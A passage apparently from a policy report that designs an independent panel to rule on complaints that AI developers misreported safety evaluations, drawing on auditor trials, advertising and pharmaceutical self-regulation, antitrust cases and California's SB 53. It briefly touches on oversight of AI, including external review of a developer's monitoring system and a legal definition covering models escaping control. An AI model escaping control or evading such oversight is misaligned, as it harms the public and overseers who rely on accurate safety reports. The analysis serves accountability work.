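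These reasons help explain why Anthropic is paying an evaluator, but they do less to explain why it chose a business partner. Knowing how banks use Claude helps with testing safeguards in a commercial product, but it is of little use in judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A company as large as Accenture can probably assemble a large team faster than a small nonprofit can, which is an advantage. Anthropic and Accenture could still have announced a separation between Faculty and the business group, with separate managers and bonuses. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not acknowledge or address the potential conflict.

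Koivula and Tlaie cite the older case of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. (Accenture was once Andersen's consulting arm, but broke away before Enron collapsed.) The parallel is loose, since Andersen sold advice to the company it audited, while Accenture sells services built on Anthropic's models to others. But in both cases, an honest report could damage the firm's other business.

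Accenture's staff may well be careful evaluators, but they would be poor choices to vote on a complaint against Anthropic, because a complainant who lost would point to the business group as a conflict of interest.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on who should pay an inspector comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required highly polluting plants to have private auditors measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years, randomly assigning 233 of 473 plants to it (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

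At those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff from engineering colleges then made surprise visits to some of the plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. Independent measurements put the share at 59 per cent. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The reform cut these false readings by about 80 per cent, which would leave roughly 6 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come only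 from finding more honest auditors. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

The old system closely resembles how developers now hire evaluators, since the company under inspection picks the inspector and often pays. The open letter's conditions would not have ruled it out. A plant could have met them by hiring an auditor that it did not own, had no other business with, and paid the same amount whatever the reading. The auditor would still have known that it might lose next year's contract over an unwelcome reading. An evaluator with a public reputation has more to lose from a false report than an obscure pollution auditor does, but the letter's conditions are too weak if they let the developer choose the evaluator.

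It's less clear how far the results apply to a panel. The researchers introduced every change except the accuracy bonus at the same time, so the trial can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements mattered most. A panel that copied only the central payment might get much less of the benefit. The repeat measurements also gave the researchers a fairly objective standard. An outsider can similarly check a log by counting the successes again, but no such standard exists for how much elicitation is enough. Paying panel members for accuracy would be dangerous when nobody knows the right answer.

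Gujarat's auditors also worked under a regulator that could punish polluting plants. A voluntary panel has no such backing, and its members would not usually depend on a developer for their next case. The trial therefore applies more directly to embedded evaluators, and to outside testers whom a panel might hire to rerun a disputed test, than to panel members. The panel should choose and pay those testers itself, then have a second team repeat a random sample of their work.

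### Disclosure and recusal

A panel loses very little expertise by publishing its members' interests. It would lose only people who want to keep their finances private or whose contracts forbid them to name clients. Tucker and colleagues compare three existing systems. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable public database of its experts' declarations, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports, and the IPCC keeps the declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. The public database suits a small panel best, since a complainant can object before the case starts, which is much better than waiting for a journalist to find a tie. POGO (2021), an American watchdog group, told the US National Academies that their failure to disclose committee members' potential conflicts had left their credibility "on shaky ground".

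Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it, and can make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration.

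The panel therefore also needs recusal, meaning that a member with a tie takes no part in the case. Suppose a roster has 60 experts, 12 of whom have run hacking evaluations, and 24 of the 60 have a disqualifying tie to the accused developer. Those 24 include 9 of the 12 hacking specialists, since a developer is most likely to have hired specialists. Recusal leaves 36 experts, but only 3 who have run the kind of test in dispute. Also excluding everyone with a tie to a rival developer might leave no specialists.

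Someone other than the panel member should decide whether a tie is serious enough to disqualify them. Tucker and colleagues recommend a standing committee on conflicts of interest for the UN panel, and here a few roster members who are not hearing the case could make that decision. The developer and the complainant should be able to object to a member and give reasons, but neither should have a veto, because a developer could use it to remove whoever knew most about the test. Members should be disqualified if they have already said in public that the system card in question was misleading, but not merely for a general record of criticising AI companies.

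### Drawing names at random

Random selection stops the organisers, or a developer with influence over them, from picking sympathetic members. It doesn't exclude members with ties to the developer, so they have to be recused before the draw. If three names were drawn from the full roster of 60, the chance that none of them had a tie would be (36 × 35 × 34)/(60 × 59 × 58), or about 21 per cent.

If three names are drawn at random from the remaining 36, the chance of getting none of the three hacking specialists is (33 × 32 × 31)/(36 × 35 × 34), or about 76 per cent. The panel can avoid this by drawing one name from the three specialists and two from the other 33. The developer could then guess fairly well who the specialist would be, but it still couldn't choose that person.

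### How long should a former employee wait?

Because this field changes so fast, a cooling-off period can exclude the people whose knowledge is most current. If the panel had a two-year rule in November 2026, it could accept only former employees who left the developer before Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex came out. They would know how the company used to run its tests, which may be of little help in reading its current logs. A one-year wait would exclude fewer useful people. Time since leaving is also a crude measure of financial interest, because someone who left five years ago may still own shares, while someone who left last year may have sold everything. The rule on shares should therefore apply however long ago the person left, though ordinary pension funds, which often hold some Google or Microsoft shares, can reasonably be exempt. Nobody should ever judge a test that they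 helped to design or report.

Members also have to wait before working for the accused developer after a case ends. They could promise not to accept a job or contract from it for a year. Retired professors would lose little, but a young engineer would be giving up one of the few employers in her field for that year. Paying her for her work on the case would make the promise easier to accept, so a panel that insists on unpaid members makes this safeguard harder on them.

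### Members from other fields

Panel members without conflicts of interest are easiest to find outside AI. A statistician can work out whether missing logs could change a result. A forensic accountant can trace how a number changed between drafts, and a retired judge can interpret a promise in a safety framework. But none of them can say from experience whether a better prompt would have doubled a model's score.

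A panel of three could have one evaluation specialist and two members from other fields. The other two might defer to the specialist on every technical question, which would make any tie she has to either side matter more. The panel can call other specialists as witnesses, including people with ties to the developer, to explain the test and debate it in front of both sides. Bell Labs made an insider a member of the committee that investigated Schön, but an insider can also explain how a company works as a witness, without a vote.

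### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated in 2025 at roughly $10 million to $50 million. One such contribution would probably pay for a small panel and a legal reserve. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors among companies after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

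The fund doesn't exclude any experts, and the fees it pays could attract more. It breaks the payment link between a developer and the person judging it, which is the part of the Gujarat reform that a private body can copy most easily. But it does not remove conflicts of interest that come from old shares, friendships or the hope of a future job. It also does not provide access to models, which developers would still have to promise separately.

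The contributors would still share interests. A panel could censure one developer without much fear for its budget, but it might hesitate to condemn a practice that all the contributors followed, such as leaving repeated attempts out of their system cards. Tucker and colleagues, writing about the UN panel, recommend ring-fenced or pooled contributions and a firewall between a panel's scientific work and its secretariat. A trust like the Oversight Board's, funded several years in advance, would also reduce the risk.

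## How does competition between developers affect reporting and complaints?

Competition can tempt a developer to misreport a test, because an honest report may delay a launch while rivals win customers. It also gives those rivals a reason to check the report and complain about it. A panel would want their complaints, since few other outsiders understand the tests as well as they do, but some complaints would only be attempts to slow a competitor down.

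### When misreporting pays

Suppose a test shows that a new model has crossed a capability threshold, and the required safeguards will take a month to build. Launching without waiting for them is worth $300 million to the developer. A developer that cares only about money will misreport the result if that gain exceeds the chance of an adverse finding multiplied by the loss the finding would cause. To deter it, the loss must exceed $3 billion if the chance of a finding is 10 per cent, or $750 million if the chance is 40 per cent.

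A panel could plausibly raise the chance by that much. Suppose half of all misreported results lead to a complaint. If critics without the logs can prove one complaint in five, the chance of a finding is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 per cent. If a panel with the logs can prove four in five, the chance is 40 per cent. Encouraging more complaints would achieve less by itself. Even if every misreported result led to a complaint, critics without the logs would prove only 20 per cent of them, and the loss would still have to exceed $1.5 billion.

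The panel has less control over the loss, because it can't impose fines and depends on customers, investors and public authorities to react. For a developer with revenue of $30 billion a year, $750 million is 2.5 per cent of annual sales, a loss that a few large customers could cause. For a listed company worth $1 trillion, it is a fall of less than 0.1 per cent in the share price, which would go unnoticed on an ordinary day. Investors could easily impose a loss of that size, but it's hard to predict whether they would. Anthropic's shares fell below their flotation price for the first time on the day in November 2026 that Axios published employees' warnings about unreleased models, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. The IBTimes UK article doesn't show that the warnings caused the fall.

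Wrongful findings are unfair, and they also weaken deterrence. If an honest developer has a 10 per cent chance of an adverse finding, misreporting raises that chance by only 30 percentage points, to 40 per cent. The loss from an adverse finding must then exceed $1 billion to deter misreporting, instead of $750 million.

This model leaves out several things. The developer gains from an early launch immediately but bears the loss perhaps a year later, by which time the manager who wanted the launch may have collected a bonus and left. The model also excludes the harm an unsafe AI model does to the public, unless somebody makes the developer pay for it. Many misleading reports are accidental, and some people at these companies would refuse to publish a false result for any amount of money. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs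 us". Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI anonymously told the same reporters that they feared their leaders would put profit before safety. We can't infer from either statement what either company would do with $300 million at stake.

The gain from misreporting also depends on what rivals do. A month's delay costs $300 million partly because competitors keep selling. If they also had to report honestly and build safeguards, the delay would cost less. A panel that covered all the leading developers could therefore reduce each developer's temptation to misreport, even if it didn't raise the penalty.

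Heavy penalties can discourage developers from admitting mistakes. Suppose a developer discovers an honest mistake in a system card after launch. If it keeps quiet, it has a 40 per cent chance of a finding against it that would cost $750 million, so its expected loss is $300 million. If it publishes a correction and the panel and the public treat that as an admission of guilt, it loses $750 million. A correction makes financial sense only if it would cost the developer less than $300 million, so the panel would have to treat a company that reports its own mistakes much more gently than one it catches.

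### Who would join?

Suppose that membership of the panel's scheme is worth $100 million to any developer, because customers trust members more, and that an adverse finding costs a developer $750 million. A careful developer has a 2 per cent chance of an adverse finding, so its expected cost is $15 million and it joins. If the panel can read its logs, a careless developer has a 40 per cent chance, so its expected cost is $300 million and it stays out. But if the panel can read only published documents, the careless developer's chance falls to 10 per cent and its expected cost to $75 million. It then joins too, and customers can't tell from membership which developer is careful.

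The American chemical industry seems to have had the second problem. Its trade association created a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, when public opinion had turned against the whole industry after accidents such as the one at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short by the time researchers studied the programme.

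King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this worked. They used government records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same industry. They also asked business students which companies they had heard of, to measure how much each company had to lose from bad publicity.

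Large and well-known companies joined more often, as did companies that polluted more than similar businesses. After joining, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme had done harm. But they found no evidence that it had helped members improve faster.

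The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Members kept reducing theirs at roughly their earlier pace, while non-members sped up their reductions after 1990. Anyone who looked only at the members would therefore have got a much better impression of the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have spurred non-members to improve by drawing public attention to them.

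The study has weaknesses. Members may have measured their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier, and the statistical models explained only a small part of the differences in improvement. A defender of the programme replied in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had since replaced its old codes with a modernised management system and added a mandatory security programme that included third-party verification.

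King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power, whose operators also formed a body to inspect one another. That body twice gave its assessment of a member to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Like the leading AI developers, the nuclear companies were few, but regulation limited competition between them. They are therefore a poor guide to the AI industry, where a month's lead may be very valuable.

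Developers have already shown that they will copy a promise that is easy to make. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's. An AI panel should therefore make access to logs a condition of membership, even though fewer companies would join. Developers that stayed outside would still benefit from any trust in AI companies that the members earned. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) lists free riding among the main difficulties of such schemes. The panel could publish a list of members and accept complaints about non-members. It would rule on those complaints using public evidence and state that the developer had declined to supply more.

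### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety frameworks account for competition. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

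Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its original policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unless others do too.

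Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the revision. First, its tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the thresholds. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove it was high either. Second, politicians had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place on its own. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

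Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, relies mainly on an argument about competition. It warns that if one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The employee who led the revision defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, partly by arguing that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

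The argument has some force, because a pause by one company would not make its rivals' models any safer. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and then none of them has to pause first. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before anyone had tested it. It can fairly reply that changing a policy in advance is more honest than breaking it in an emergency.

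The revision may make misreporting less tempting, since less now depends on whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also makes each developer's honesty matter more to the others. Anthropic has adopted what it calls competitor-contingent commitments, under which it aims to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It can't be confident of that if it doesn't believe their system cards. A panel that checked the cards could give developers better grounds to keep conditional promises. If a developer relaxed its safeguards because a rival had supposedly released a dangerous model without any, the panel could also examine whether the evidence supported that claim about the rival.

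### How American advertisers judge one another

For decades, companies have complained to private bodies about competitors' misleading claims. In 1971 the American advertising industry, facing calls for government regulation, founded two such bodies. The National Advertising Division decides whether advertisements are accurate, and the National Advertising Review Board hears appeals. Both belong to the nonprofit BBB National Programs.

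Almost anyone can file a complaint, including consumers and campaign groups. But law firms can't act for a client they won't name, and the advertiser always learns who has complained. Companies pay a fee that rises with their revenue. BBB National Programs' *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025) sets it at $10,000 to $48,000 for a standard case and up to $79,000 for a complex one, with discounts for companies that support the organisation and waivers for hardship.

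The advertiser has 15 working days to supply evidence for its claim. The complainant then has 10 days to reply, and the advertiser has 10 more to answer. The Division may hold meetings over the next 15 days, and it decides within 20 days of the last meeting. A standard case can therefore take 70 working days, or 14 weeks. A case that raises a single simple question can use a fast track of 20 working days.

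The rules on evidence would suit an AI panel well. The complainant can't rely on anything it refuses to show the advertiser. The advertiser can keep trade secrets from the complainant, but must provide a full summary of the methods and results it withholds. The advertiser must also be able to support its claim, so it usually loses the case if it no longer has the evidence. An AI panel could similarly find a published claim "not substantiated" when the developer can no longer support it, without accusing the developer of misreporting.

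Five people hear an appeal: three from advertisers, one from an advertising agency and one from outside the industry. The three from advertisers may not work for a direct competitor of the company whose advertisement is in dispute. The panel considers no new evidence, but it forms its own view without deferring to the Division. The advertiser can always appeal, but the complainant must first persuade the Board's chair that an appeal would probably change the result.

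The Division can't fine anyone or order a company to withdraw an advertisement. It publishes its decisions, and complying with one is not an admission of wrongdoing. If an advertiser refuses to take part or to comply, the Division announces the refusal and refers the case to a government agency, usually the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which gives such referrals priority. According to BBB National Programs, companies that at first refuse to take part often come back. Conference papers published by ANA (2019), an association of American advertisers, describe referral, or the threat of it, as a key part of the system's success.

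SupplySide Supplement Journal's *How National Advertising Division has increased trust in dietary supplement advertising* puts voluntary compliance at around 95 per cent. That figure comes from the trade press, and it is harder to measure whether advertisers comply than whether they promise to. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 143 closed cases, including 12 that ended in a referral to government. Another 20 were follow-ups on whether an advertiser had obeyed an earlier decision. The Board heard eight appeals that year and upheld the Division in all of them.

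Rivals brought 106 of the 143 cases, and consumers brought none. The rivals' cases ended as follows.

| Outcome of competitors' complaints, 2025 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Advertiser supported all the disputed claims | 5 |
| Advertiser supported some claims and had to change or drop others | 19 |
| Advertiser had to change or drop the claims | 41 |
| Closed without a decision on the claims | 12 |
| Follow-up on an earlier decision (4 of them referred to government) | 23 |
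| Other referrals to government | 6 |

Complainants won at least partly in 60 (92 per cent) of the 65 cases that the Division decided on the evidence. The fees probably discourage weak complaints, and rivals choose the advertisements they think they can challenge successfully. Still, a success rate this high suggests that competitors know what to look for. They sell similar products, run similar tests and can tell when a claim is implausible. An AI developer's engineers likewise know how much a model's score usually rises with better tools or more attempts, so they may notice when a competitor's score is suspiciously low.

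The Division already reviews advertisements for AI products, including Microsoft's Copilot and Apple Intelligence. In a 2025 AI case, it recommended changing a productivity claim because the supporting study showed only that people felt more productive. Judging whether a safety test supports the developer's conclusion is a very similar task. But the Division would probably turn away a complaint about a system card, since it deals with commercial messages and can decline cases too technical for it to analyse.

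### The British drug industry's code

Britain's pharmaceutical companies have a similar system for complaints about how prescription medicines are promoted. The industry's trade association set up the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority in 1993 to apply its code, which many companies outside the association have also agreed to follow. Before complaining, a company must try to settle the dispute directly with its rival at a senior level. If the talks fail, the authority sends the complaint to the accused company for a written answer, and a small panel decides the case from the documents. Either side can appeal to a board with an independent, legally qualified chair.

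A company in breach must pay a charge and promise in writing to stop. If a competitor's allegation fails, the competitor pays the charge instead, which gives it a reason to leave out weak allegations. In serious cases the appeal board can reprimand a company publicly, require a corrective statement, or have the authority audit its procedures. The board can also report the company to the trade association, which may suspend or expel it. Breaking a written promise is a separate offence. The government's medicines regulator keeps its legal powers.

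In 2023 the association suspended Novo Nordisk for two years because the company had sponsored weight-management training for health professionals without making its involvement clear enough. The suspension was embarrassing and widely reported, but the company could still sell medicines, and that September it launched its weight-loss drug Wegovy in Britain. A developer expecting $300 million from an early launch might not fear suspension from a trade body very much.

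### Informed complaints and tactical ones

Rivalry also produces complaints motivated more by sales than by accuracy. Clavio and Carrafiello's *How to stop false advertising without filing a federal lawsuit* recommends the advertising body to companies whose "market share hemorrhages", as a way to defeat a competitor's claims in months instead of years. Such a company may be entirely right about the advertisement, but it chooses when to complain, and about whom, according to its own interests.

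Some of the 2025 cases were part of long-running disputes between rivals. The mobile phone companies AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon were on opposite sides in 15 of the 106 competitor cases, including follow-ups. GuruNanda, which sells mouthwash and tooth whiteners, brought four complaints about Procter & Gamble's Crest products, and the Division found the advertising fully supported in three of them. Those were three of the five competitor complaints that failed completely that year. The other two were one by Verizon against T-Mobile and one by T-Mobile against Verizon.

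To discourage publicity stunts, the Division can refuse a case if a party announces it to outsiders, and both sides agree not to use the decision in their advertising. The advertising restriction is hard to enforce against a large company. In October 2025 AT&T ran a campaign about how often the Division had told T-Mobile to correct its advertisements. When the Division objected, AT&T sued BBB National Programs.

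Filing fees would do little to deter a large AI developer. If delaying a competitor's launch by a month is worth $300 million, a complaint with a 5 per cent chance of causing that delay is worth $15 million, nearly 200 times the Division's highest fee. The panel should therefore make clear that an open complaint is not a reason to postpone a launch, and keep the complaint confidential until it reaches a finding. It could also copy the British rule that the losing company pays. A developer should have to complain in its own name and show that it has first raised the problem with its rival. Employees need anonymity for their protection, but the panel's secretary should ask every anonymous complainant, in confidence, whether a competitor helped prepare the complaint.

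Rivals may also stay silent when they should complain, because they follow the same practice or fear a complaint in return. The advertising body reduces this problem by opening about a fifth of its cases itself, after monitoring advertisements in areas where the public can't easily check the claims. An AI panel would also need the power to open its own cases and enough staff to do so.

### The fear of leaks

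Reuters reported in October 2026 that AI companies worry that outsiders working inside their offices will carry secrets to rivals, even though the companies also promote independent evaluation as a way to make the technology safer without slowing it down. This concern helps to explain why OpenAI set strict terms when it let METR and Redwood Research examine its monitoring system. It required escorts and company-issued devices, and it kept control over redactions.

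Developers can reasonably worry that an investigation will reveal their secrets to competitors. A panel investigating a low score might see the prompts that brought out a model's best performance, the training method behind a new ability, or the name and launch date of an unreleased model. Learning that a particular method works could save a competitor months of work, even without the details. Company devices and escorts prevent panelists from copying files, but panelists can still remember what they read.

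A panel can limit how much confidential information its members see. To decide whether a developer left out a test run, members need the logs, the scores and the drafts of the system card, but seldom the training code. Staff could remove irrelevant technical details before members see a document, as long as someone independent of the developer checks what they take out. Under the advertising body's rule on trade secrets, a rival that complained in order to see the evidence would receive only a summary. The panel should also forbid its members and staff to trade in developers' shares, because an unpublished finding about a listed company could be worth a lot of money to an investor.

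None of this will satisfy a developer that fears panel members will later work for a competitor. The panel could bar members from related technical work for a rival for a year after a case, but that would make it even harder to recruit engineers, who already face limits on working for the accused company.

### Competition law

American antitrust law and its European equivalent restrict agreements between competitors that limit competition, so developers can't agree on whatever penalties they like, even to make each other more honest. King and Lenox give this legal restriction as one reason the chemical industry's association had so little control over its members.

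American courts have objected to private tribunals before. In the 1930s a guild of dress designers tried to stop shops from selling copies of its members' designs. It held its own hearings, fined members who broke its rules, and organised a boycott of shops that wouldn't cooperate. The Supreme Court ruled in 1941 that this scheme was illegal, whether or not copying designs was wrong. An agreement between AI developers to cut off a company that had lost a case before the panel would carry a similar legal risk. A hospital would face much less risk if it decided on its own to stop buying that company's models.

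Unpaid experts can create legal trouble for the organisation they serve. In 1971 an executive at a maker of boiler safety devices also volunteered on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He and his colleagues arranged for the society to receive a question about the type of device sold by a rival, Hydrolevel. The committee's chairman, who had helped to draft the question, also wrote the answer, which implied that the device was unsafe. The executive's company used the answer to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law, although it had not known what its volunteers were doing. An AI panel that let a developer's employees shape a ruling on a rival could also be held liable.

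King and Lenox suggest that "informed outsiders" should administer penalties, because a trade association faces legal and practical limits in enforcing them. An expert panel fits that description if developers don't control its decisions. It would be safest legally if it admitted any developer on equal terms, kept each company's secrets from the others, and ruled only on whether published statements were accurate. Customers and authorities could then decide separately how to respond.

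The panel should be especially careful about launch dates. Developers that agreed through the panel to delay their next models until they had better tests might reduce the danger, but they would also be competitors jointly withholding a product. Conditional promises like Anthropic's carry less legal risk when each company makes its own and relies on what its rivals have published. The risk grows if the companies negotiate those promises in private, so they should keep such talks out of the panel's meetings unless the competition authorities have approved them.

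## What can a private panel not do without law behind it?

A private panel can't fine a developer, stop a release, or make a developer hand over evidence. It can offer witnesses and its own members only the protection that developers have promised. Governments have some of these powers, and California already bans certain misleading statements about AI risk. But no law in force by late November 2026 appears to give someone who suspects a misreported test the right to an official ruling on it.

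### Five powers that a contract can't create

Suppose the developer that left the five-attempt score out of its system card never joined the panel's scheme and doesn't reply when the panel asks for the logs. The panel can publish the refusal, but it can't force the developer to hand over the logs. A public prosecutor can often demand them with a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence, and ask a court to enforce it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September 2026 about cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

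A developer that did sign could still break its promise. The panel could sue for breach of contract, but the model might be obsolete before the case ended. Arbitration would be faster, so the agreement could send disputes over access to a private arbitrator, whose decisions American courts normally enforce. Under a 1925 federal law, arbitrators can also summon witnesses who never signed the agreement, such as a contractor who ran the test. But that power comes from Congress, and a panel might not have it if it called itself an arbitrator without hearing a real dispute between two parties.

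A private panel can give witnesses only limited protection. A developer can promise not to punish staff who give evidence, but an engineer who is dismissed anyway may have to prove that this was the reason. A legislature can instead require the company to prove that it had another reason.

Only the law can protect panel members from lawsuits by people who never promised not to sue. In the United States, the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 gives this protection to doctors who judge other doctors. Reviewers are generally immune from damages if they made a reasonable effort to find the facts, gave the accused doctor notice and a fair hearing, and reasonably believed that their action was justified. An AI panel that followed the procedures described earlier would meet similar conditions, but Congress has passed no such law for AI.

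Unpaid members of an American nonprofit already have some legal protection. The Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields volunteers from liability for ordinary carelessness if they receive no more than $500 a year beyond their expenses. A panel that paid its members a daily rate would lose this protection. But the act does not protect the nonprofit itself or excuse reckless statements, and a volunteer may still need a lawyer to get a claim dismissed.

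A private panel needs a developer's consent to fine it or delay a release, while a court or regulator does not. Developers could agree to pay fines, as British drug companies agree to pay charges under their code, but a company facing a large fine could leave the scheme. They could also promise to delay a release when the panel asked, although a joint promise of that kind might break competition law.

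### California's ban on misleading statements

The law closest to the panel's work is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids developers of the largest models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how the developers manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

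These rules cover much of what appears in a system card. Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and it can do so in the system card. But the law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping control. A false score on a hacking test might fall under this definition, but the reversed chart of "dishonesty rates" in Anthropic's system card almost certainly would not.

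Omissions are harder cases. In the imagined case, the developer truthfully reported that its model solved 6 of 20 exercises but left out the run in which it solved 17. A court might find the statement misleading because of that omission, especially since the developer added that the model did not reach its threshold. If the developer had published no score at all, the attorney general could argue that it had failed to summarise its results, but might struggle to identify a misleading statement.

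Only the attorney general can sue for a violation, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Lawmakers originally proposed $10 million and added the good-faith exception later, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For a company with revenue above $500 million, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's sales. In the earlier example, where misreporting a test was worth $300 million and the chance of an adverse finding was 40 per cent, the state would have to prove 750 violations to cancel out the gain. The law doesn't define how to count violations, so one misleading table might count as one or several.

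The law's rules on records would also leave a gap. A developer that redacts part of a published document must describe and justify the redaction and keep the removed text for five years. But this rule covers only redactions, so it would not stop the developer from deleting the log of a test run that never appeared in the document.

Staff who report problems get better protection. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against such an employee for reporting a suspected violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. If she sues, she need only show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can ask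 a judge for an urgent order while the case continues.

The list of people she can safely tell does not include a private panel. This part of the law also does not cover contractors, like the one in the earlier example who knew about unpublished scores. An older California statute gives other employees some protection, but it too mainly covers reports to public authorities and managers. The panel's secretary should therefore tell potential witnesses about these limits before they send anything, and suggest that they take legal advice on reporting to the attorney general first.

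### What California has enforced

No court appears to have penalised a developer under SB 53, the law on which the Midas Project based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, but he used older laws. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and does not mention SB 53.

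Part of the suit does concern misleading the public. Bonta called OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive and asked the court to make the company change its practices and give up any resulting profits, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Either order could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's maximum penalty. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office.

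Under California's Unfair Competition Law, courts can find a practice fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even without proof of intent. This standard is close to the panel's proposed first finding, whether a published account misled its readers. But the case mostly concerns how OpenAI secured and supervised its tests, so the court may never consider whether a particular score was accurate. Bonta chose this case after an attack that drew worldwide attention. He would have less reason to assign staff to an allegation that one table in a system card left out a test run.

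### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most capable models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with California's as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Once New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the state's attorney general can sue large developers that make false statements or fail to file required reports, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to assess developers and report every year. That office could help a panel because its staff would work on AI full time and might understand a technical referral better than a general prosecutor's office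 would.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, whether or not anyone complains, and neither of the other two states' laws provides for audits in the same way. But a developer may release several models between audits, and a complaint made in November 2026 about a system card would come more than a year before the first required audit.

California has instead begun to regulate the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with California law must register with the state, keep reports for ten years, and avoid financial or other interests expected to impair their objectivity. They can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject matter at the audited company within the past year. Audits are still optional but may help a developer limit its legal liability, according to Mondaq's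 *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to speed up parts of the work and asked a group of experts how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws.

### Sixty experts and the European Commission

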